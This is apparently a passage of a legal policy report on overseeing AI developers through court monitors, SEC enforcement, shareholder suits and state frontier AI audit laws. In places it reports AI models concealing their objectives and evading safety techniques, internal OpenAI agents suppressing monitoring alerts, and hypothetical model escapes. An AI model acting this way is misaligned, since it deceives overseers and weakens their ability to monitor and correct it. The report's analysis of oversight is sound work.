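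Biedscheid refused the monitor for a different reason, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order the owner to stop the pollution but may not close the plant. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, with Meta's platforms as the factory, the content and advertising as its products, and the harm to children as the pollution. In his view, the state wanted a monitor who would measure the pollution, but also choose which pollutants to test, set the acceptable levels, and make the owner manufacture a different product.

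The judge had similar doubts about the state's proposals for Meta's algorithms, which he called "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." He also thought an order on how Meta ranks content would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. During the trial, he had warned both sides that he was "not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one," according to News From The States.

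Instead of a monitor, New Mexico gets written status reports from Meta by June 30 and December 31 each year.

| Question | Consent judgment with the other states | New Mexico's order |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | A settlement during trial of claims about deception and children's data | A jury verdict on deception and a judge's finding of public nuisance |
| Who appoints the overseer | Meta and the states' committee, jointly | Nobody, because the judge refused a monitor |
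| Who pays | Meta | No overseer to pay; Meta writes its own reports |
| What the overseer may see | Staff, systems and data, except privileged material | No outside access; the state sees what Meta reports |
| What the overseer can compel | A plan to correct any material weakness | Nothing, though the state can ask the judge to enforce the order |
| Who reads the reports | The states' committee, with summaries for the public | The court and the state |
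| How long it lasts | Apparently five years | Five years, which an appeal could delay |

New Mexico's order is stricter in some ways. Besides following the chatbot rules, Meta must have a person review each report of new child sexual abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it to the national center that receives such reports. Meta also needs the state's approval for the screens that direct users to safety information. But Meta has said it will appeal, and the five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the order applies only to children in the state and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the new features.

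The difference over the monitor follows largely from Meta's consent. A judge who imposes a monitor on an unwilling company must justify each of the monitor's powers, and the company can challenge each one on appeal. Approving a settlement is easier. Under the test that applies in their federal court, which the states and Meta cited in their joint motion, the judgment must be fair, reasonable and equitable, must not violate the law or public policy, and should fall within the general scope of the plaintiffs' case. Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment on the day she received the motion, but the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, with technical experts involved. Meta agreed to the auditor in exchange for a release from the states' claims.

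Biedscheid's reasoning does not rule out a narrower monitor. He objected to a monitor who would set the standards, so a state might do better to write the standards into the order and ask only for an expert to measure compliance. California could try this in its nuisance case against OpenAI.

### Terms that could apply to model safety

The rules on selection, access and correction would need little change for an AI developer. Joint selection would let the developer reject a competitor's consultant and the states reject one of the developer's regular contractors. Access to raw data would let an auditor read the original transcripts of a safety test instead of the developer's summary. The duty to correct a material weakness would apply to a broken monitoring system much as it does to a broken age check.

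An attorney general should probably not copy the exclusion for deceptive statements. The most likely case against an AI developer is that it misdescribed its safety work, and the auditor would be best placed to compare the developer's later statements with its records. Full confidentiality is easier to defend for AI than for teen safety, because a detailed report could show attackers how to get around a safeguard. If the full report were kept confidential, the states would need staff or advisers who could understand it, since few outsiders could point out what they had missed.

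Meta's product terms are harder to adapt to AI developers. An auditor can check whether the overnight block starts at midnight and whether Meta answered 90% of reports within six hours, but no equivalent number shows that a model is safe. An order could require a developer to run a named set of tests before each release, keep experimental models off the internet, and tell the state within three days if one escapes. An auditor could check all of these, but a developer could pass every check and still release a dangerous model, because the tests might miss the danger or the model might behave differently once people use it. The most important decision to review would be the developer's judgment that the results are good enough, and Biedscheid did not want a monitor to make that kind of decision.

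The agreement's treatment of competitors might appeal to AI developers, who often argue that strict rules for one company help its rivals. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent obligations, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to an hour on each app, the overnight block lengthens to nine hours, and Meta pays the states more. Competitors can become bound through their own settlements, legislation, or voluntary compliance that someone verifies. An AI developer could similarly agree to basic outside testing immediately and to stricter testing once its main competitors accept it too, though the stricter stage might never begin. Meta's settlement also entitles it to better terms from a state that later gives a competitor an easier deal on comparable claims. With a similar clause in an AI case, one lenient settlement could weaken the first developer's terms too.

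A consent judgment in federal court should also stay within the general scope of the plaintiffs' case, so a state that sues only over a chatbot's effect on teenagers might have trouble adding an auditor for experiments on unreleased models. A state that wants such an auditor should include the developer's testing and containment practices in its original complaint.

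## Securities enforcement and compliance consultants

AI developers describe their safety work to investors as well as to customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other securities, can act against a company that misleads investors. Some of its settlements require the company to hire a compliance consultant, whose recommendations it must generally adopt. This route became more relevant in late 2026, when Anthropic offered shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a document that investors can sue over.

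### The elements of securities fraud

The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers private companies that raise money from investors as well as companies listed on a stock exchange.

The rule prohibits half-truths but usually not silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A developer could mislead investors by telling them that its new model had passed four tests for dangerous abilities while leaving out a fifth that it had failed. If it said nothing about testing, investors would need to find a separate duty to disclose the result, such as one imposed by the SEC's rules on what a prospectus must contain.

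A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Materiality is easier to show in a securities case than in a consumer case, where the Federal Trade Commission has to connect a safety claim to customers' choices. An AI system that attacks another company's network may not put off many customers, but it can bring lawsuits and new restrictions that reduce the value of the developer's shares. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning would make it hard for the company to argue that safety isn't important to investors.

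Under Rule 10b-5 the SEC must also prove that the defendant meant to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth. The SEC can instead use section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue under section 11 of the same act, which makes a company liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares, even if the falsehood was an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

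Courts generally dismiss claims over vaguely optimistic statements, such as "we are a leader in responsible AI," because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Sincere opinions also have some protection, but under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. For example, a chief executive who says "we believe our model is safe to release" implies that someone has examined whether it is safe.

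Forward-looking statements are harder to challenge because a 1995 law protects many of them from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings. The law does not protect statements made in initial public offerings or apply in cases brought by the SEC. Even then, a court may still decide that specific warnings kept a prediction from misleading investors.

### The "AI washing" cases

Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. On March 18, 2024, the SEC (2024) announced settlements over such claims with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with penalties totaling $400,000. Later cases involved a restaurant technology company and the founder of a shopping app.

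| Defendant | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have that capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its own voice AI took drive-through orders without human order takers | Early units used another company's technology, and most orders on its own version needed human help | An order to stop the violations, with no fine |
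| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, April 2025 | The app completed online purchases without human help | Contractors completed nearly all of them by hand | A civil lawsuit and criminal charges |

Presto made its claims in official filings as well as in public, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. NYU Law's database of enforcement actions lists section 17(a)(2) among the provisions in the case, so the SEC did not need to prove that Presto lied on purpose. It also lists a rule that requires listed companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures that get important information to the people who write the filings. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, described the settlement as non-monetary.

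Saniger's case shows that securities enforcement can reach a company that is not publicly listed. Nate was private, but Saniger raised over $42 million by selling its shares, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). He marketed the app as working "like magic" (Leiva, 2025) and assured one investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine," according to Quinn Emanuel. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced a parallel indictment in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*.

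A less well-known case is closer to a false safety claim. In 2024 the SEC charged the former chief executive, finance chief and audit committee chair of Kubient, an advertising technology company, over share offerings that raised more than $33 million. It alleged the company overstated its revenue and misrepresented tests of an AI tool for detecting fraudulent advertising. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. An AI developer would face a similar case if it sold shares after inventing the results of a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

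The settlements with Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto do not appear to have required a compliance consultant, and no AI-washing settlement from 2026 is known to have required one. The defendants were small, and Presto had left Nasdaq by the time it settled. A consultant makes more sense at a company that will stay in business and has procedures worth repairing.

### What a compliance consultant does

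The SEC has used consultants most often at brokers and investment advisers, whose compliance programs it regulates directly. In December 2021, for example, J.P. Morgan Securities paid the SEC $125 million and agreed to hire one because it had failed to keep employees' business messages on their personal phones. The terms vary, but a typical undertaking has these steps:

1. The company chooses a consultant who is "not unacceptable" to SEC staff, pays the bills, and opens the relevant files and staff to the consultant.
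2. The consultant reviews the policies that the order covers, often within about three months, and sends a written report to both the company and the SEC.
3. The company adopts the recommendations by a deadline. If it considers one unduly burdensome, impractical or inappropriate, it must propose another way to achieve the same goal.
4. The company and the consultant try to agree on any alternative. If they can't, many orders make the consultant's decision final.
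5. The company certifies in writing that it has complied and supplies evidence. Some orders also bring the consultant back a year later to check whether the changes worked.

The company usually cannot dismiss the consultant without the staff's approval, and the consultant must not take other work from the company for two years after the engagement ends.

A compliance consultant might tell an AI developer to report every escape by an experimental model to the developer's securities lawyers within two days. The developer might object that its engineers need a week to work out what happened, and propose a short initial notice followed by a full report. If the consultant rejected the compromise, the developer would have to meet the two-day deadline. A monitor under the Justice Department's guidance can only recommend changes, so a compliance consultant can have more authority, though over a much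 smaller part of the company.

### Richard Breeden at WorldCom

A federal judge gave an outsider far broader authority at WorldCom, a telephone company whose accounting fraud eventually reached about $11 billion. The SEC sued on June 26, 2002, a day after the company admitted to improperly recording $3.8 billion of expenses. WorldCom agreed to have a corporate monitor, and Judge Jed Rakoff appointed Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, a week after the suit.

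Breeden first worked to prevent the company from destroying documents or making excessive payments to executives. With both sides' consent, Rakoff later extended the job to internal controls and how the board worked. Breeden's August 2003 report, *Restoring Trust*, made 78 recommendations, and WorldCom, by then known as MCI, agreed to adopt them all. Breeden wanted many of them in the company's founding documents so that later managers could not quietly drop them.

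| Question | Typical compliance consultant | WorldCom's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | A settlement with the SEC | An SEC lawsuit over a large accounting fraud, with the company's consent |
| Who appoints the overseer | The company, unless SEC staff object | A federal judge |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| What the overseer may see | Records and staff relevant to the policies under review | Records and staff across the company |
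| What the overseer can compel | Adoption of recommendations or an acceptable alternative | Limits on executive pay, and reforms that the company had agreed to accept |
| Who reads the reports | The company and SEC staff, usually in confidence | The judge and the parties, with the main report public |
| How long it lasts | Until the review and any follow-up are complete, often a year or two | No fixed end at the start; it continued after the 2003 settlement |

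WorldCom was an extreme case because the company was heading into bankruptcy, its former managers faced prosecution, and it would have lost its remaining credibility by refusing the monitor. A profitable AI developer with good lawyers would be in a much better position to refuse. But the case shows that a securities lawsuit can lead a judge to appoint a monitor who watches how an operating company is run.

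### Safety claims in Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and the SEC declared it effective on November 18. That day the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) states on its cover that no regulator has judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus, so the SEC's clearance does not confirm the company's claims.

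The cover also refers to Anthropic's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility." Investors could not win a claim based on this phrase alone, because a court could not say how much commitment would make it true. The description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, is much more concrete. The trust can generally elect and remove directors who will form a majority of the board. If a private agreement prevented it from doing so, investors could prove the statement false.

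The most useful statements to test are among the risk factors, which take up about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure the models' alignment, or how closely they behave as their developers intend, "may decline" as a result, Nolan reports.

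An investor challenging that sentence would try to show that the ability had already declined by November 18. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges of this kind. It had told investors that outsiders might misuse users' data, although it knew that one company already had. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders pursue a similar claim against Facebook.

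The best evidence against Anthropic would be an internal report, written before the offering, that a test no longer caught deception in the newest model and that nothing had replaced it. Investors suing under section 11 would not have to prove that the people who drafted the prospectus had seen the report, but to win under Rule 10b-5 they would have to show that Anthropic knew the word "may" had become misleading, or was reckless about it.

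Anthropic would have good defenses. It had disclosed in the same passage that its models were already better at evading safety techniques, so investors knew that the problem had begun. Alignment also has no agreed unit of measurement, and the company could argue that new methods had made up for the broken test. An investor would need evidence that Anthropic's own researchers thought they had not.

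Another risk factor is safer for the company. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes an admission that Anthropic's safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented." That wording avoids Facebook's mistake. The statement could still be a half-truth if Anthropic had left out an incident, such as the theft of a model, so serious that a general admission misled investors. But an ordinary safeguard failure would only confirm what the company had said.

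Frank warnings therefore protect a company from liability without making its models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even if that is right, a misleading tone is hard to sue over. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so investors could already find the estimate that the filing's drier language might seem to obscure.

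Claims made outside the filing also count if investors would rely on them. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that, before the offering, Anthropic defended its safeguards as the "strongest" after a researcher resigned in protest. A court would probably treat that as a boast unless the company had tied it to a specific comparison. A claim that Anthropic follows its published safety framework would be easier to check. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has procedures for publishing risk reports and for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. If Anthropic skipped a required review but told investors it had followed these procedures, the dispute would be about a fact. Anthropic could still change the policy, as it has several times since 2023, provided it didn't mislead anyone about which version it was following.

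OpenAI may soon face the same scrutiny. In June 2026 it submitted confidential paperwork for a possible share offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A public prospectus would presumably have to explain the nonprofit's control of the company and its power to delay models. Investors could then compare that account with what the directors do. OpenAI has also raised money privately, and the antifraud rules already cover what it told those investors, as Saniger's case shows.

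### What a consultant would check at an AI developer

If the SEC did prove such a case, a consultant would most likely review the developer's disclosure controls. In 2021 First American Financial, a title insurance company, paid $487,616 because its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the executives who made public statements about it had not been fully informed. An AI developer could have the same problem if its researchers saw a model evade monitoring while the lawyers drafting its filings relied on an older, more reassuring test.

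The consultant could read test results and interview researchers to find out who knew what, and could then require a faster way of reporting problems, which would make it harder for managers to remain ignorant of bad results. But a developer with perfect disclosure controls can still release a dangerous model, as long as it tells investors about the danger. To extend the consultant's work further into testing or containment, the SEC would have to connect those practices to the misleading statement, for example by showing that the developer had told investors it ran certain tests before every release.

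### The SEC's current enforcement policy

The SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025, with fraud involving AI among its priorities. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) describes the Saniger case, filed two months later, as a sign that the Trump administration would keep pursuing individuals who lie about AI. But Saniger was accused of outright fabrication. The SEC has said it wants to concentrate on clear fraud, so a dispute over whether a safety test was good enough would be far less attractive to it.

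In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds over its public statements about cybersecurity, after Russian hackers had used its software to enter government networks. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including claims over the company's risk factor disclosures, but allowed a fraud claim over a security statement on its website. The statement made specific assertions about matters such as passwords and access controls, and the SEC alleged that employees knew they were untrue. The SEC, under new leadership, dropped the case in November 2025. A safety framework on an AI developer's website could support a similar claim, but the current SEC may not want to bring one.

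Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April 2025, has long argued that large fines on companies can hurt the shareholders the SEC is supposed to protect. In principle, this makes a consultant a reasonable alternative to a fine. But his view could also lead the SEC to charge an executive instead of the company, in which case nobody would review the company's procedures.

### Lawsuits by shareholders

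Shareholders can sue even if the SEC does not. In a class action, one or more investors sue for everyone who bought shares at a price inflated by a false statement. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, they usually cannot demand the company's internal documents until a judge has refused to dismiss the case, so until then they depend on former employees, leaks and public records. Most cases that survive dismissal end in a payment, often from the company's insurers. Investors who have lost money generally want compensation, and they gain little from a monitor if they have already sold their shares.

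Companies may also be able to keep some of these claims out of court. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a company's share offering over a requirement that investors use private arbitration, though state law may still restrict such requirements.

A derivative suit is more likely to change how a company works. Shareholders bring it on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any money goes to the company. Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sue its directors after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. An AI developer's board that never asked about model escapes would face the same argument, but a board with an active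 safety committee would have a strong defense.

In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a derivative suit over the crashes of its 737 Max aircraft. Insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and create an ombudsperson for employees to take concerns to. Such changes put more safety expertise inside the company without bringing in an outside reviewer. Shareholders of an AI developer could also ask for an independent reviewer. The directors might accept one in exchange for a smaller payment, but a court would be unlikely to impose one.

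Anthropic's shareholders have an additional claim because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over that balance if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a small fund or a wealthy critic could qualify. The claim matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because its founders control 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder decisions, so other investors cannot outvote them. But Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict, so a board that had carefully discussed a model's dangers before releasing it would probably win.

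## State frontier AI laws and the Illinois audit requirement

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual audits. Most of the Illinois law repeats earlier laws in California and New York, which require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Those two states can fine a developer that breaks its framework, but their laws don't require an outsider to check whether it has.

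### The model the three laws share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The three laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can probably comply with most of their terms using one set of documents.

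The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A data center with 10,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. Later training such as fine-tuning counts too, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the strictest apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

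All three laws are about catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The suicides in many of the state lawsuits against OpenAI would not meet this definition.

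A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. But SB 53 sets no particular standards for these documents, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer has to explain how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it can set its own limit on acceptable risk.

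| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
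| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California and New York both considered going further. According to another committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but delayed the requirement to let the young AI auditing industry grow. The final law does not require audits. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that gave the attorney general access to a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That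 version also required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

New York's governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It reduced the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the attorney general's right to the unredacted protocol. A large developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

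The attack on Hugging Face exposed a large gap in the incident rules. The theft of a model, or a developer's loss of control over one, generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the harm is catastrophic. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The company later admitted that agents used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. That conduct looks closer to the definition, though the state would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

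### The Illinois audit

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a company that has already trained a frontier model and first passes $500 million in annual revenue in 2028 would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029. The audit requirement would apply to it from April 1, 2029.

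In Illinois, today's leading developers must have a framework starting on the same day the audit requirement takes effect, so an auditor hired that January would have almost no record of compliance to examine. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the public might not see the first one until late 2028 or 2029. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first required one.

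The developer chooses the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify if it had worked with such experts. A research group such as METR already has the experts but might have more trouble meeting the auditing standards. Accountants have developed those standards over decades, and AI safety has no equally settled equivalent.

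Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but they don't stop the developer from rehiring an agreeable auditor every year or offering the firm other work soon after the audit. The Justice Department's policy on monitors forbids such work for at least two years afterward. Neil Getnick's objection to letting companies nominate their own monitors is stronger here, because prosecutors can at least reject a company's nominees.

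The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. For security, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read sensitive material at its offices. These restrictions are reasonable, but they would slow down an auditor who needed to compare thousands of pages of test records. The law does not mention interviews or tests of the model itself. An auditor could argue that assessing a company's controls requires talking to the people who operate them, and could disclose any refusal to allow interviews in the report's description of its methods.

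The audit covers the framework, the reports on new models, the internal-use summaries and the law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Covering that ban is a strength, since Meta's auditor does not check what Meta tells the public about its safety features. The audit does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in separate sections of the law. However, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor could still check whether the developer followed that process.

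The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

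The word "substantially" leaves room for judgment. A developer that ran 19 of 20 promised tests might pass, unless the test it skipped was for biological weapons.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

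The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials to have an unredacted copy of the report sometimes, because it exempted such copies from the state's public records law. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might demand one in an investigation or lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so a copy should exist. But the attorney general needs a reason to ask for it, and the developer may have redacted the finding that would supply one. The developer must, however, describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. If it removed a page from the section on deviations, officials would at least know to ask about that section.

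| Question | Illinois audit |
|---|---|
| What triggers it | Becoming a large frontier developer, with no breach needed |
| Who appoints the overseer | The developer, without state approval |
| Who pays | The developer |
| What the overseer may see | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, subject to the developer's security rules |
| What the overseer can compel | Access to those materials, but no changes to the company |
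| Who reads the reports | The developer receives the full version; the state and the public receive a redacted one |
| How long it lasts | Every year for as long as the company qualifies |

### Auditing a framework that the developer wrote

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reasonably presents the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. However, the developer will write most of the rules itself, so the auditor will mainly verify that the developer kept the commitments it chose to make. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company did not write.

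OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how much an audit depends on the wording of the developer's commitments. It commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. An auditor could ask for that document and compare its date with the model's release date. The decision itself would be harder to fault, because the framework makes it a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. If two tests suggested that a model had crossed a danger threshold and three suggested that it hadn't, OpenAI could release the model without violating its framework.

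Some commitments are even looser. OpenAI, for example, commits to estimating risks using its system of risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable." An auditor who found no estimate for one kind of risk would have to show that making one had been practicable, and the researchers who skipped it would probably say it had not been.

The auditor can also look beyond whether the developer kept its promises. A framework that left out one of the ten required topics would break the law even if the developer followed it faithfully. The review of internal controls could also reveal serious problems. If the safety team received test results an hour before a launch, the auditor could report that the team had no real chance to object, even if the developer had carried out every promised step. Because the audit covers false statements, the auditor could question a claim in the framework itself. For example,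 OpenAI describes its evaluations as "state-of-the-art," and an auditor might find that the company's own researchers disagree.

Developers have an incentive to make fewer and vaguer commitments, because each specific commitment gives an auditor another way to find a deviation. Publishing the frameworks counters this incentive to some extent, since anyone can compare them. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

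### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI faced its first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. The dispute was over its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, when following it was still voluntary. The framework divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and to require safeguards even during development if a model reaches Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

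In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the framework required against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

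Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked that autonomy.

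That answer has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, had listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. If OpenAI's reading is right, it had made an important safeguard depend on a capability it could not yet measure well. Second, according to the Midas Project, an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

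Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents' wording didn't look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, said High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This gives some independent support to the Midas Project's view that cyber capability alone was enough. But the "probably" helps OpenAI, because even a careful reader with no stake in the argument was not certain.

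SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. In a case against OpenAI, a judge would have to decide what the company's framework required and whether the company did it. The judge might give little weight to an interpretation that OpenAI published only when it released the model.

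California has not publicly acted on the allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Bonta's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed." Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to choose its own safety plan, be honest about it, and follow it, and the company may change the plan.

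An outside auditor like the one Illinois will require would have seen the autonomy tests and the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and would have had to say whether the release was a material deviation. OpenAI could have disagreed, but the public would have had more to judge by than two interpretations of an unclear sentence.

### OpenAI's narrower framework

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, more than three months after the allegation, and named it as its official framework under California's law. Before then, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for that role. California can now fine the company for breaking the new framework. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, but breaking it is not in itself grounds for a fine.

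OpenAI plausibly has reasons other than evasion for keeping its ambitious research policy separate from its compliance document. It would hesitate to experiment with a new safeguard if every failed experiment might break the law. It also has to satisfy the European Union's code of practice, which covers some risks, such as harmful manipulation, that the state laws largely leave out.

The new framework does promise less, however. Not For Private Gain lists what it leaves out:

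- The Preparedness Framework provides for stopping further development of a model that reaches a Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. The new framework does not.
- The older document provides for working with outside parties on evaluations and on tests of safeguards. In the new one, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input."
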